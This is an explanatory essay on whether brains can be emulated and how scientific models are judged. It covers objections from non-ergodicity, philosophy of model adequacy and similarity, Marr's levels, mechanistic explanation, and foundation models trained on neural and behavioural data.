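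1. To simulate a brain from the laws of physics, someone would need the equation that governs it and its exact starting state. That means describing about 10²⁶ interacting particles and an environment that constantly exchanges energy and information with them.
2. Nobody has such a description or could make the measurements for it.
3. Learning a model from data does not solve the problem, because a brain and its surroundings are complex systems whose behaviour is non-ergodic. Past data is therefore no guarantee of what they will do next.
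4. Even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one path through life. It would not predict an open environment.

A process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. For example, someone who rolls a die 600 times will average about 3.5, and so will 600 people who each roll once.

To show how this can fail, Landgrebe and Smith borrow a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round a fair coin multiplies the player's money by 1.5 or by 0.6. The average multiplier is 1.05, so a large crowd of players gains 5 per cent a round on average. But a typical player who keeps playing gets about as many wins as losses. A win and a loss together multiply their money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so they lose about 5 per cent a round.

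Among players who start with £100, the average after 100 rounds is about £13,000, while the typical player has about 52 pence. A few extremely lucky players hold almost all the money. Someone who studied only the average would badly misjudge what will happen to any one player.

Human lives are probably non-ergodic too. One person's experience over 80 years differs from a snapshot of 80 people of different ages. A program that learns by imitating past behaviour may well fail in situations absent from its data, so Landgrebe and Smith have identified a real weakness of that method.

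### Does non-ergodic behaviour rule out a model?

The gamble shows that a non-ergodic process can have a correct model. Its rule fits in one sentence, and a computer can simulate any number of players and calculate both averages correctly. Landgrebe and Smith anticipate this reply and say that the simple example does not generalise to real complex systems. They may be right, but then non-ergodicity is not what makes a brain impossible to model, and they need a separate reason to think its rules can't be found.

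A model built from a brain's parts depends much less on past behaviour repeating itself. A chess program that knows the rules can continue from a position nobody has ever seen, because the rules are the same in every game. Similarly, a person may face a situation that is new to them, but the sodium channels in their neurons will open at about the same voltages as before, so an emulation with the right rules for its neurons doesn't need past examples of every situation.

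The comparison with chess is imperfect because a brain changes its own connections as it learns. An emulation that has to stay accurate for years also needs the rules by which synapses grow, weaken and disappear. These rules are among the hardest things to measure because the changes take hours or days and involve long chains of chemical reactions. For long simulations, the difficulty of measuring them is a more serious problem than non-ergodicity.

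### Does an emulation need every particle?

The figure of 10²⁶ particles matters only if an emulation has to track each one. Landgrebe and Smith are right that meeting Deutsch's principle would require a complete physical description, because the principle is about perfect simulation. But an emulation only has to reproduce a brain at a chosen level of detail. If the brain has scale separation, with a cut-off at the level of synapses and ion channels, a modeller needs a few numbers for each of perhaps 10¹⁵ synapses, and there are around a hundred billion times fewer synapses than particles.

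Nobody has proved that the brain has such a cut-off. Landgrebe and Smith stress that mental abilities depend on the whole system working properly, and that intoxication or illness can disrupt them. A small amount of LSD can change someone's whole experience, which suggests that a good model will need some chemistry. But LSD works by binding to particular receptors, and a model can include receptors without including every atom in them. Heat constantly rearranges the atoms in a brain while the person's memories and personality stay the same, so these can't depend on the exact arrangement of the atoms.

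The exact starting state also matters less. Chaos and noise would soon make the emulation's activity diverge from the person's even if both started in the same state, so the emulation can start from any realistic pattern of activity, as long as it has the right long-lasting structure.

### Does an emulation need to predict the world?

An emulation does not have to predict its environment. A human brain works without being able to predict the weather, the news or what a stranger will say next, because it receives signals from the world and responds to them. An emulation can do the same through cameras and microphones, or in a virtual world. Landgrebe and Smith are right that one simulated brain would not model everything around it, but this does not count against it as a model of the brain.

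They also hold that intelligence is the ability to respond suitably to non-ergodic events without any preparation, and that people have this ability. Even if they are right, the brain does this by some physical process, and an emulation that reproduced the process would respond in the same way. They could deny that anyone will ever be able to reproduce it, but that would assume the conclusion they set out to prove.

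### What remains of the objection

The strongest part of their case is the practical point that nobody can record every neuron or test every connection in a human brain, so some of the values in a model will have to come from other sources. Whether a human brain can be emulated therefore depends largely on whether modellers can work out what neurons do from their structure and chemistry. Landgrebe and Smith are confident that adequate models will never exist, while the hopeful forecast from the Allen Institute puts full emulations of a fly and a zebrafish three to eight years away. Neither forecast has much support until someone shows that the method works in a small animal.

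Young zebrafish could be a good test. Researchers have recorded about 70,000 neurons in a single fish for two hours while it reacted to moving patterns and flashes of light, and in 2025 they expected to have the same fish's connectome within about a year. A modeller could learn the link between structure and function from other fish, build a model from this fish's anatomy alone, and compare the model's activity with the recording. Success would be good evidence that a preserved human brain contains enough information to build a working model of it. If models kept failing in an animal that scientists can measure so thoroughly, it would be hard to expect better from a human brain.

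## Can a model be correct, or only useful?

No model will match a brain in every detail, so none can be correct if "correct" means perfect. But a model can be right about particular things, to a stated degree of accuracy, and many uses of models depend on this. Many scientists and philosophers therefore judge a model by whether it is good enough for a particular purpose, which works well as long as they know what the purpose is.

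### What Box meant

The statistician George Box wrote in 1976 that all models are wrong. He warned scientists not to keep adding detail in the hope of reaching a correct model, and thought they should look instead for the errors that matter to the problem at hand. The better-known version, that all models are wrong but some are useful, comes from his later work.

In a 1979 passage that Lemire (2021) quotes, Box gave the example of the ideal gas law, PV = RT, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. It ignores the size of the molecules and the attraction between them. For a standard amount of carbon dioxide at 0 °C and ordinary pressure, the law predicts a volume of 22.41 litres, and the real volume is about 22.26 litres. At 27 °C and 100 times that pressure, the predicted volume is more than four times the real one, because the gas has turned to liquid. Box thought there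 was no need to ask whether such a law is true. He said that if "true" means the whole truth, the answer is no, and that the only interesting question is whether the law is "illuminating and useful".

The statistician David Cox objected in 1995 that just saying all models are wrong is unhelpful, because the word "model" already implies simplification. He was commenting on *Model Uncertainty, Data Mining and Statistical Inference* (Chatfield, 1995), which pointed out that standard statistical methods implicitly assume a "true" model, something many would regard as a fiction. Cox agreed that a few formulas could never describe a complex system exactly, but he thought an idealised model could still capture its important, stable features.

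A subway map shows the difference between simplifying and making a mistake. Winsberg and Harvard, in *Scientific Models and Decision-Making*, note that nobody complains that the real Broadway line isn't orange, or that the map doesn't show whether a line crosses water by bridge or tunnel. But if the map showed two nearby stations as a single dot, passengers would try to change trains where they can't. Similarly, leaving the dendrites out of a model neuron is a simplification, but giving it the wrong time constant is an error.

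*Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?* (2022) proposes reserving the word "incorrect" for models that imply the existence of things that don't exist, or the absence of things that do. Such a model can still be useful. In 1824, for example, the engineer Sadi Carnot worked out the limit on steam engine efficiency using a model that treated heat as a fluid, which it is not.

*Coherence, charity and triangulation in statistical modelling* (2026) reverses Box's remark, claiming, "Most models are correct, that's why they are useful." Its argument comes from the philosopher Donald Davidson, who held that we could not work out what someone's words mean unless most of their beliefs were true. The paper treats a model as a set of beliefs, but modellers routinely include assumptions that they don't believe, such as that a neuron has no shape. Davidson's argument therefore applies better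 to the conclusions that modellers draw from a model than to its assumptions.

### What could make a model correct?

Modellers usually know from the start that some of their assumptions are false, so their models usually aren't correct in the simplest sense, which is having true assumptions. Some models aren't made of assumptions at all. James Watson and Francis Crick built their model of DNA from metal plates and wire. A metal plate can't be true or false, but the claim that the chemical bases in DNA fit together as the plates do can be.

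Another answer is that the model has the same structure as its target, meaning that their parts can be paired one-to-one in a way that preserves the relations among the parts. Such a pairing is called an isomorphism. For example, if one station lies between two others on a train line, its dot lies between theirs on the map. Sandberg and Bostrom's strict definition of emulation requires this kind of match between a program's rules and a brain's.

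Shared structure is not enough to make one thing a model of another, because many unrelated things share structure. The equation for the leaky neuron's voltage also describes a cup of coffee cooling to room temperature, but the coffee is not a model of a neuron unless someone uses it as one. Winsberg and Harvard point out that the solar system existed for billions of years before the physicist Niels Bohr made it a model of the atom.

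It is also unclear how a model can match a herd of deer, since a mathematical structure can match only another structure and a herd doesn't seem to be one. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen replied that scientists compare a model of a deer population with a graph of the data. He argued that, for a scientist who accepts the graph, asking whether the model fits the graph is the same as asking whether it fits the deer.

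Bokulich and Parker (2021), in *Data Models, Representation, and Adequacy-for-Purpose*, reject this because scientists constantly distinguish their data from the world. A meteorologist whose rain gauge reads 35 mm on a windy day will conclude that more than 35 mm fell, because wind can make a gauge collect too little water. Nguyen (2016), in *On the pragmatic equivalence between representing data and phenomena*, traces van Fraassen's mistake to the premise that representing something a certain way commits a person to believing it is that way. The distinction between data and the world matters for brain models too, since the Fudan group fitted its model to a scan, not to the neurons themselves.

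### Similarity in stated respects

The philosopher Ronald Giere suggested that scientists claim only that a model is similar to its target in certain respects and to a certain degree. For instance, they can claim that the positions and velocities of the Earth and the Moon are very close to those of two points that attract each other according to Newton's law of gravity. This claim can be true even though the Earth is not a point. Scientists have to say which respects they mean, because any two things are similar in some way, as a walnut and a brain are both wrinkled.

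In 2013 the philosopher Michael Weisberg turned this idea into a formula. The modeller lists the relevant features of the model and the target, and divides them into attributes, which are what a system does or is like, and mechanisms, which are how it works. In a simple version, where the modeller just counts features, the similarity is

S = (θA + ρM) / (θA + ρM + αa₁ + βm₁ + γa₂ + δm₂)

A and M are the numbers of attributes and mechanisms that the model and target share. The model alone has a₁ attributes and m₁ mechanisms, and the target alone has a₂ and m₂. The Greek letters are weights that the modeller chooses. S is 1 if the two share every feature that counts, and 0 if they share none.

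To try this on the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, suppose a modeller lists seven features:

| Feature | Type | Model | Real neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fires when its voltage rises far enough | Attribute | Yes | Yes |
| Fires faster with more input | Attribute | Yes | Yes |
| Can fire in bursts | Attribute | No | Yes |
| Voltage leaks through the membrane | Mechanism | Yes | Yes |
| Ion channels produce the spike | Mechanism | No | Yes |
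| Dendrites carry signals to the cell body | Mechanism | No | Yes |
| A written-in rule resets the voltage | Mechanism | Yes | No |

If every weight is 1, the similarity is 3/7, or about 0.43. A modeller who cares only about what the neuron does can set the weights for mechanisms to 0, and the similarity rises to 2/3. One who cares only about how the neuron works can set the other weights to 0, and the similarity falls to 1/4. So the same model can be a fairly good or a poor likeness of the same cell, depending on what the modeller wants to know.

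These numbers depend on how the modeller chooses to divide the features. The result would fall if they listed each type of ion channel separately, for example. The formula is therefore more useful for making a modeller's priorities explicit than for measuring correctness.

It also treats features one at a time, but Rice (2019) argues in *Models Don't Decompose That Way* that scientists usually can't separate the accurate parts of their best models from the inaccurate ones. In Engelken and colleagues' networks, for example, how sharply each model neuron starts a spike looks like a minor detail, but it affected whether the whole network was chaotic.

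Similarity explains how scientists can use two models that contradict each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* gives the example of two models of the atomic nucleus. One treats the nucleus as a drop of liquid, which helps explain how it can split. The other places its protons and neutrons in separate energy levels, or shells, which explains why certain numbers of them are especially stable. The nucleus cannot be both, but it can resemble each in different respects.

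### Agreement with everything observable

Van Fraassen's own view, constructive empiricism, is that science aims only for theories that are "empirically adequate", meaning that everything they imply about observable things is true. On this view, scientists can accept a theory that mentions electrons without believing that electrons exist. *Mathematical modelling in Physics* (2025) quotes Stephen Hawking taking a similar view, that it is "meaningless to ask whether [a theory] corresponds to reality" and that its predictions need only agree with observation.

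Empirical adequacy is more demanding than it sounds, because it covers everything observable in the past, present and future, including what nobody happens to observe. No finite set of experiments could show that a theory meets this standard. Van Fraassen asks for no more than this because two theories could agree about everything observable and disagree about the rest, and no observation could tell us which is right.

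Critics reply that he draws the line in an odd place. By "observable" he means visible to the unaided senses, so seeing something through a microscope doesn't count. The squid axon that Hodgkin and Huxley studied can be about a millimetre thick, which is easy to see, but a typical neuron in the human cortex is too small. Critics think it would be strange to believe in the axon and stay neutral about the neuron.

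His standard also covers only what actually happens. In the earlier example, if neurons A and B never fire separately, all three accounts of their effect on neuron C are empirically adequate. But to predict what removing B would do, a surgeon needs to know which account is right.

### Are predictions the only test?

In 1953 the economist Milton Friedman argued that scientists should judge a theory by its predictions about the things it is meant to explain, not by whether its assumptions are realistic. He thought that an important theory explains a lot with a little, so it has to leave out nearly everything and will always look unrealistic.

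One of his examples was the formula for a falling object, s = ½gt², which assumes no air. It predicts that an object dropped from 20 metres will land after 2.02 seconds. A heavy ball takes very nearly that long, but a feather takes much longer. The air pressure is the same in both cases, so to tell whether "no air" is close enough to the truth, we have to compare the prediction with the fall, not just measure the air.

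He also considered the leaves on a tree, which grow roughly as if each one had worked out how to get the most sunlight. Leaves don't work anything out, but the assumption correctly predicts that they will grow more densely on the sunny side.

The standard reply is that false assumptions cause trouble when conditions change. If someone turned a potted tree so that its bare side faced the sun, Friedman's assumption that leaves move to wherever the light is best would imply that they switch sides. In fact, the leaves stay on their branches, and the tree has to grow new ones. A gardener who knows how light affects growth would predict this, but someone who relied on Friedman's assumption might not.

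The philosopher Daniel Hausman compared judging a model to buying a used car. A test drive is good evidence of how the car will run on similar roads, but a buyer who wants to know how it will run next winter should look under the bonnet. Friedman could reply that next winter's performance is just another prediction to test, which is true, but the buyer can only test it after paying for the car.

Friedman was right that realism isn't valuable for its own sake. *Mathematical modelling in Physics* notes that models with few parameters tend to predict better. A model with many parameters can fit chance patterns in past data that won't recur.

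But models have uses besides prediction. *Data science and the art of modelling* (2020) describes Lorenz's equations as a "brutal simplification" of the equations for fluids. They showed that irregular motion can come from chaos in a system with only three variables, though they are useless for forecasting the weather in any real place.

### Verification, validation and confirmation

Even if prediction were the only test, passing it would not prove that a model is right. In 1994 Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz argued in *Science* that nobody can verify or validate a computer model of a natural system. Verifying a model means showing that it is true. This is possible in mathematics, where a proof can take everything relevant into account, but people who model groundwater or climate never have all the relevant measurements and must fill the gaps with assumptions.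 "Validation" should mean only that a model has no known flaws, but people often take it to mean that the model is accurate.

They also pointed out that although a correct model's results will match observations, it is a mistake to conclude that a model is correct because its results match. A wet street doesn't prove that it rained, since a pipe may have burst. A wrong model's results can also match because two of its errors cancel out. Prinz and colleagues' many versions of the stomach circuit all behaved realistically, but they could not all have the settings of the same lobster.

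Comparing a program with a known mathematical solution does not verify a model of nature either. Checking Euler's method against the exact formula for a leaky neuron shows that the program solves the equation accurately, but not that the equation describes real neurons. Engineers often call this narrower check "verification", which makes it easy to confuse with verifying the model itself.

Oreskes and colleagues concluded that observations can only partly confirm a model. Each match between the model and observations gives some support, and matches under many different conditions give more.

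*Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (2017) repeats Oreskes's point that a failed prediction doesn't show which part of a model is wrong, because a model combines theories, measured values, algorithms and a general picture of the system. When the fly model got the neuron Phantom wrong, for example, its silent neurons were the likely cause, but an error in the wiring could have had the same effect.

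The philosopher Wendy Parker thinks that even the phrase "confirming a model" is misleading. Scientists usually know that a model's assumptions are partly false, so there is no point in gathering evidence that the whole model is true. Worse, success on one task can make people trust the model on unrelated tasks. This has happened with the fly model, which scored 91 per cent.

### Adequacy for purpose

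Parker argues that scientists should instead test whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose. Other scientists and philosophers had recommended this before, and in 2020 she gave it precise definitions. A purpose is a goal, such as predicting a hurricane's path or teaching geography. She defines two kinds of adequacy:

- A model is adequate for a purpose *in one instance* if using it on that occasion achieves the purpose.
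- A model is adequate for a purpose *in a type of use* if using it in that way, in those circumstances, is very likely to achieve the purpose.

A stopped clock that shows 3.15 is adequate for telling the time if someone happens to look at it at 3.15. It is not adequate in the second sense, because people who look at it at other times will almost always be wrong. Parker's own example of the second sense is a computer model of storm surge, the rise in sea level that a hurricane causes. The model would be adequate if forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center, using it in their normal way, could nearly always predict whether the water would reach dangerous levels in the next 48 hours.

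Some purposes can be achieved to a greater or lesser extent, so Parker also defines fitness, which comes in degrees. If one model reliably raises students' test scores by five points and another by ten, both may be adequate for teaching, but the second is fitter.

Whether a model is adequate depends on five things together: the target it represents, the user, the method, the background circumstances and the goal. The fly model provides an example of each:

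| | Shiu and colleagues' use | A change that could make the model inadequate |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Feeding and grooming circuits of an adult fly | A process that depends on constant background activity, such as sleep |
| User | Neuroscientists who don't trust its exact firing rates | Someone who takes those rates literally |
| Method | Excite some neurons and see which others respond | Look for the effects of inhibiting neurons that are already silent |
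| Circumstances | Researchers can check predictions in living flies | Nobody can check, as with most neurons in a human brain |
| Goal | Predict which neurons move the proboscis | Predict everything a fly does |

A model's users and their methods of measurement can also affect how it should represent its target. Parker describes a model with equations so complex that its users can't find the explanation in them. Such a model might explain more if it were less accurate. In another of her cases, a simplification amplifies errors in the measurements that the model starts from. The same model might work well with a better method of measurement.

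She gives an example from the Netherlands, where researchers wanted to compare water policies for the Rhine delta up to 2100. They needed a model fast enough to try many policies within a five-year programme, and clear enough for the people affected to explore it with them. They checked whether it correctly showed when past lake levels had crossed the threshold for serious damage. They could not check its long-term forecasts directly, so they tested whether changing the dikes in the model reduced flood damage by plausible amounts.

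Direct tests of a model are often impossible or undesirable. For example, a model of how radioactive material spreads should not have to wait for a reactor accident to be tested. Scientists can test it with other materials in other places, but success on flat ground is weak evidence that it will work for a reactor surrounded by hills.

### How this differs from accuracy

A model's representational accuracy is how closely its parts and relations match those of the target. An evaluator can check this one part at a time, and every part of an accurate model should fit good measurements wherever anyone tests it. A model can be adequate for its purpose even with large errors that cancel out, or errors that users know how to correct afterwards. Weather forecasters, for example, adjust the output of a model that always predicts temperatures slightly too high. An error in one part therefore doesn't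 show that a model is inadequate unless the evaluator also knows how the model achieves its purpose.

Less accurate information can even be the better choice. Bokulich and Parker give the example of a scientist who wants to know whether an asteroid killed the dinosaurs, and so needs to find out whether the impact and the extinction happened at the same time. A precise dating method that makes every date wrong by the same few million years can still answer her question, while a method that is right on average but scatters its dates widely could not.

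A model's purpose can also show which errors need fixing. Shaun Marcott and colleagues reconstructed global temperatures over the past 11,300 years to find out how unusual recent warmth is. Their records smoothed out short warm periods, which would make recent warmth look more unusual than it is. After estimating how much variation they had missed, they concluded that recent temperatures were higher than in about 72 per cent of the period, not 82 per cent. The smoothing would have mattered much less to a scientist interested only in the average temperature of each millennium.

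### Objections to Parker's view

The philosopher Joel Katzav argues that adequacy for purpose is too hard to establish for climate models, because nobody can show that they will predict the distant future to within a given margin. He suggests asking only whether a model's results are real possibilities, roughly, outcomes we have no good reason to rule out. Parker replies that revealing real possibilities is itself a purpose, and an easier one to achieve. Katzav's proposal is therefore a version of her view.

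Some scientists want only to describe a system accurately. Parker answers that accurate description can be a purpose too. This is a fair reply, but it makes her view less of an alternative to judging models by accuracy, because anyone who cares only about accuracy can accept all of it.

Under Parker's definition, an excellent model is inadequate for a user who doesn't understand it. This may seem unfair, but the judgment applies only to that user, and the best solution may be to train the user or improve the method. Scientists often need to know whether a model will work in their actual conditions, even if it would work in better ones.

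The most serious worry about judging models by usefulness is that it seems to make accuracy just another feature, like speed or ease of use. As computers improve, practical limits may disappear, and the most faithful models may be best for nearly everything. Parker agrees that detailed, faithful models are desirable for many purposes, but she thinks some reasons to prefer simpler ones will remain because human minds are limited. A perfect emulation of a brain, for example, could be as hard to understand as the brain itself.

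A model can be useful even if the outcome it warns about never happens, but its usefulness may still depend on its accuracy. Topos Institute's *All models are wrong, but…* (2022) describes a model that is excellent because its prediction turns out to be false, since the warning led people to change their behaviour and saved lives. But the model predicted how many people would die *if nobody changed their behaviour*, and that may well have been right. If it had been badly wrong, the changes might have been a waste.

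### When the people who use data didn't make it

Bokulich and Parker extended the view from models to data, arguing that a dataset is good or bad only for particular purposes. Wallis (2026) argues in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling* that this can be a poor way to evaluate data when different people produce and use it.

Her example is research on microbiomes, the communities of microbes in places such as the human gut. Researchers typically read fragments of DNA from a sample, use software to estimate which microbes are present, and put the results in a public database. Years later, other researchers may use the results to answer questions that nobody had thought of when the data were produced. The original researchers can't test their data against a purpose they don't know about, and the later users may not know which choices the original researchers made.

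*A cost and community perspective on the barriers to microbiome data reuse* (2025) surveyed more than 700 microbiome researchers, many of whom had trouble with data processing and with metadata, the records of how a sample was collected and handled.

One remedy is for producers to tell users about known faults. The Microbiology Society's *There is no bad data, there is only data* describes standard tags for marking genetic data that has them. Users can then exclude the faulty data or look for it, for instance to test whether their software copes with errors. This fits Bokulich and Parker's view well, since a fault that causes problems for one user can help another. They also allow evaluators to consider the range of purposes that data could serve. But a producer who wants to serve many unknown purposes has good reason to aim for general accuracy, so Wallis's challenge limits how far purpose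 can replace accuracy.

Brain simulation has the same division of labour. The teams that map a connectome mostly don't build the later models from it, and they can't foresee every use. People have already used fly connectomes to study feeding and to make videos of flies playing *Doom*. If a mapping team tolerated every error that didn't matter for feeding, it might ruin the map for studying vision.

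### Purposes that require accuracy

Some purposes require a degree of accuracy, so a model's usefulness can depend on its correctness. Parker's example is a scientist who wants to predict whether something will happen, and to do so for roughly the right reasons, by accounting for the main factors that determine it. A model that got the right answer by luck, or because its errors cancelled out, would fail this purpose even if every prediction came true.

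The purpose also determines what the model has to be accurate about. A barometer's reading usually falls before a storm, so a walker can use it to decide whether to take a coat. Someone who wanted to prevent storms would need a model of what causes them, because holding the barometer's needle in place would not stop a storm.

Some goals are too vague to test a model against. Parker notes that evaluators first have to work out what would count as success, which can take a lot of thought. The goal "predict which neurons move the proboscis" is clear enough to check in an afternoon with a few flies, but "simulate this person's brain" can't be tested until someone specifies which of the person's abilities, habits and memories the simulation has to get right.

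## Should a brain model be judged by its predictions or by its mechanism?

A model can predict what a brain will do without working the way the brain does, and for some purposes prediction is enough. But accurate prediction doesn't by itself explain the brain, because many different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Since 2025 researchers have trained large AI models on brain recordings and human choices. These models often predict better than earlier ones, but neuroscientists disagree about how much of the brain's workings they explain.

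### Marr's three levels

In his 1982 book *Vision*, the neuroscientist David Marr argued that we can ask three questions about anything that processes information. An owl hunting in the dark shows how they differ:

- What problem does it solve? The owl has to find the direction of a sound.
- What algorithm does it use? A sound from the left reaches the left ear first, by up to about 0.15 ms if the ears are 5 cm apart. The owl's brain compares the signals from the two ears at many different delays and finds the delay that lines them up.
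- What physical parts carry out the algorithm? Axons of different lengths delay the spikes from each ear by different amounts. They lead to a row of neurons that fire most when spikes from both ears arrive together, so the most active neuron in the row indicates the direction.

Marr called these the computational, algorithmic and implementational levels. "Computational" is a confusing name because it refers to the goal of the calculation and not its steps.

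Two brains can match at one level and differ at another. Like owls, gerbils locate a sound by the difference in its arrival time at the two ears, but many researchers think gerbil brains do this by comparing the total activity of two large groups of neurons. If so, a model of the owl's algorithm might correctly predict where a gerbil turns its head but be wrong about how the gerbil's brain locates the sound. Such a model would simulate the gerbil without emulating it.

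### Kaplan and Craver's requirement

The philosophers David Kaplan and Carl Craver argued in 2011 that a model in neuroscience explains something only if it maps onto the mechanism responsible. The model's variables must correspond to the mechanism's components, activities or properties, and the mathematical relations between the variables must correspond to causal relations between those components. The model can still simplify and leave things out.

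One of their examples of a model that fails is about fingers. Most people can wag both index fingers in parallel, like windscreen wipers, if they do it slowly. As they speed up, the fingers suddenly switch to moving towards each other and apart again. In 1985 Hermann Haken, Scott Kelso and Herbert Bunz described this with one equation:

dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

Here φ is how far one finger is ahead of the other in its cycle. It is 180° when the fingers move in parallel and 0° when they mirror each other. The ratio b/a falls as the fingers speed up. While it is above 1/4, both patterns are stable, so the fingers return to the pattern they were in after a small disturbance. Below 1/4, only the mirror pattern is stable, and fingers moving in parallel switch to it.

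The equation predicts the switch, but a and b don't correspond to any neuron, nerve or muscle. Kaplan and Craver concluded that it describes the movement without explaining it. For instance, nobody could use it to predict the effect of an injury that cut the nerve fibres between the two halves of the brain.

An essay in The Transmitter points out that the Hodgkin–Huxley equations both predicted the shape of a spike and explained it as the result of sodium entering the cell quickly and potassium leaving more slowly.

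### Explaining without a mechanism

The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta replied in *Minimal Models and Canonical Neural Computations* (2014) that some models explain a neuron's behaviour without mapping onto a mechanism. One of her examples is normalisation, in which a neuron's response depends on how active its neighbours are. A simple version is

R = D / (σ + N)

where D is the input driving the neuron, N is the total input driving its whole group, and σ is a constant. Suppose σ is 10. In dim light D might be 10 and N might be 40, so the response R is 0.20. If the scene becomes ten times brighter, D rises to 100 and N to 400, but R rises only to 0.24. The response mostly reflects the neuron's share of the group's input. This is useful because the brightness of everyday scenes varies more than a millionfold, while a neuron can fire at most a few hundred times a second.

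Researchers have found normalisation in the visual cortex of mammals and in the fruit fly's sense of smell, and different arrangements of cells seem to produce it. Chirimuuta argues that the normalisation formula explains why neurons in such different animals behave alike, because they face the same problem and normalisation is an efficient solution. A detailed model of the fly's cells would obscure what they have in common with the mammal's.

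A supporter of Kaplan and Craver can correctly answer that the usefulness of doing something doesn't explain how a brain does it. Chirimuuta's kind of explanation addresses Marr's question about what problem is being solved, while a mechanism addresses his separate question about the physical parts. Someone who wants to predict how a drug that blocks inhibition will affect a patient's sight still needs the mechanism.

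### Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?

Finding a mechanism is hard even with perfect data. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to a computer chip that engineers already understood completely, the MOS 6507 from the Atari video game system of the 1970s and 1980s. Another team had photographed the silicon and traced the connections between all 3,510 transistors, the chip's tiny switches. The result was in effect a connectome, accurate enough to run the original games in simulation.

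Jonas and Kording treated three games as the chip's behaviours: *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. They simulated the chip starting up each game and analysed the results as if they had recorded them from a brain:

- They removed one transistor at a time. Removing any of 1,565 made no difference, and removing any of 1,560 stopped all three games. The other 385 mattered for some games only, so a careless researcher might announce the discovery of a "*Donkey Kong* transistor". In reality, these transistors do simple jobs, such as part of an addition, that only some games happened to need.
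- They treated each transistor switching on as a spike and looked for what made it "fire". A few transistors responded strongly to the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, but the five they examined had no direct role in setting it.
- They used software that sorts neurons into types by their connections. It found several types of transistor, although the chip has only one.
- They tested whether past activity in one region helped to predict activity in another, a common way to look for influence between brain regions. This correctly showed that the chip's registers, which hold numbers, affect its accumulator, which holds results. In *Pitfall* it missed the influence in the other direction.
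- They looked for patterns in the activity of the whole chip and found the signal of its internal clock, but this revealed little about how the chip processes information.

An engineering student learns that the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it and sends numbers to a circuit that can add them. None of the methods produced an account like that.

Jonas and Kording accept the objection that a brain isn't a microprocessor, but they point out that many of the differences make the chip easier to study. It has no noise and only one type of part, and a researcher can remove any transistor. Their argument is less convincing if nearby neurons tend to do related jobs, as they seem to in many brain regions, because studying what makes single neurons fire would then reveal more than studying what makes single transistors switch. They reply that this organisation may partly be an illusion.

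Another objection is that neuroscientists test hypotheses as well as running standard analyses on data. For example, Lloyd Jeffress proposed in 1948 that brains locate sounds with delay lines, and Catherine Carr and Masakazu Konishi found them in barn owls about forty years later. Jonas and Kording accept that the right structure would be fairly easy to test once someone had thought of it, but they worry that there are far too many possible models of a brain to find the right one by guessing. They also say that their damage experiment would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation, which is how a careful experimenter would design it.

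The study is therefore weak evidence that neuroscience can't succeed, but good evidence that more data won't be enough without better methods. Mineault (2026) finds in *The Future of the Brain, past and present* that the field's analysis tools are much like those of 2014, with one exception.

### A model of what mice see

Another approach is to train a model to predict the brain's activity and leave its mechanisms for later. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) did this for the visual cortex of mice in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*. A foundation model is a large AI model trained on a lot of data and then adapted to many tasks. The group trained their model's core on more than 900 minutes of recordings from about 66,000 neurons in eight mice watching videos. To model a new mouse, they kept the core fixed and adjusted only the parts that deal with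 that mouse's eyes, behaviour and individual neurons.

A neuron responds slightly differently each time the mouse sees the same video, so even a perfect model could not predict every response. The group therefore divided the correlation between predicted and recorded activity by the correlation that a perfect model could reach. If a perfect model could reach 0.8 and the real one reaches 0.56, the score is 0.7.

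With less than 30 minutes of recordings from a new mouse, the typical neuron's score was above 0.65. A model trained only on that mouse needed more than an hour to reach that score. The model also predicted responses to images unlike anything in its training, such as moving dots and drifting patches of stripes, though less accurately. It could predict some anatomy too. The group used the numbers that described each neuron in the model to identify which of 11 cell types it belonged to, and was right 32 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent by chance.

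That last result suggests that a model trained only on activity can learn something about structure. But the model's internal parts are layers of artificial units that don't correspond to the mouse's neurons and synapses, so it does not meet Kaplan and Craver's requirement. It also covers only part of the visual system, in mice watching a screen with their heads held still.

### A model of human choices

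Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) did something similar for behaviour in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They built a model called Centaur by further training Meta's language model Llama on written descriptions of 160 psychology experiments, with more than ten million choices by about 60,000 people.

To test it, they held back a tenth of the participants and measured how much probability Centaur gave to the choices these people actually made. On average it gave them about 64 per cent. Psychologists' own models, each designed for a particular kind of task, gave about 57 per cent, and Centaur beat them in all but one experiment. (These averages are geometric, which penalises confident mistakes heavily.)

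Centaur did even better on some tasks that were not in its training data. In a game about choosing between three options, it assigned a probability of about 66 per cent to people's actual choices, compared with 38 per cent for an existing psychological model and 33 per cent for guessing. Centaur also reproduced the variety of strategies that people use. In a game that can be played by planning ahead or by repeating whatever worked last time, some simulated players planned, some repeated and some mixed the two, as real players do.

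### The Stanford Digital Brain Project

The largest of these efforts has just begun. A Stanford team plans to record about 100 people for a total of 14,000 hours over five years and train a foundation model on the recordings, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). That is about 140 hours per person, far more than in earlier work. For example, the Meta model described in *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (2026) uses about 1,000 hours of scans from 720 people, less than an hour and a half each.

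The Stanford team will use a powerful MRI scanner to locate brain activity to within about a millimetre, and magnetic sensors to time it to within about a millisecond. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) says the team will test the model on conditions it has not seen, on other groups' data and against simpler models. These are sensible tests, and the comparison with simpler models is especially useful because a complicated model can score well by using patterns that a simpler one would also capture.

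The Transmitter reports that questions remain about whether the project is feasible and how useful it will be to science. One of the team's hypotheses looks particularly ambitious, that a model constrained by both kinds of recording and by people's behaviour could show brain activity in more detail than either kind alone, rivalling electrodes inside the skull. But the scanner has the same limitation as the scans behind the Fudan model, so the new model would have to infer the missing detail from regularities learned elsewhere, and only recordings from inside a skull could show whether it was right.

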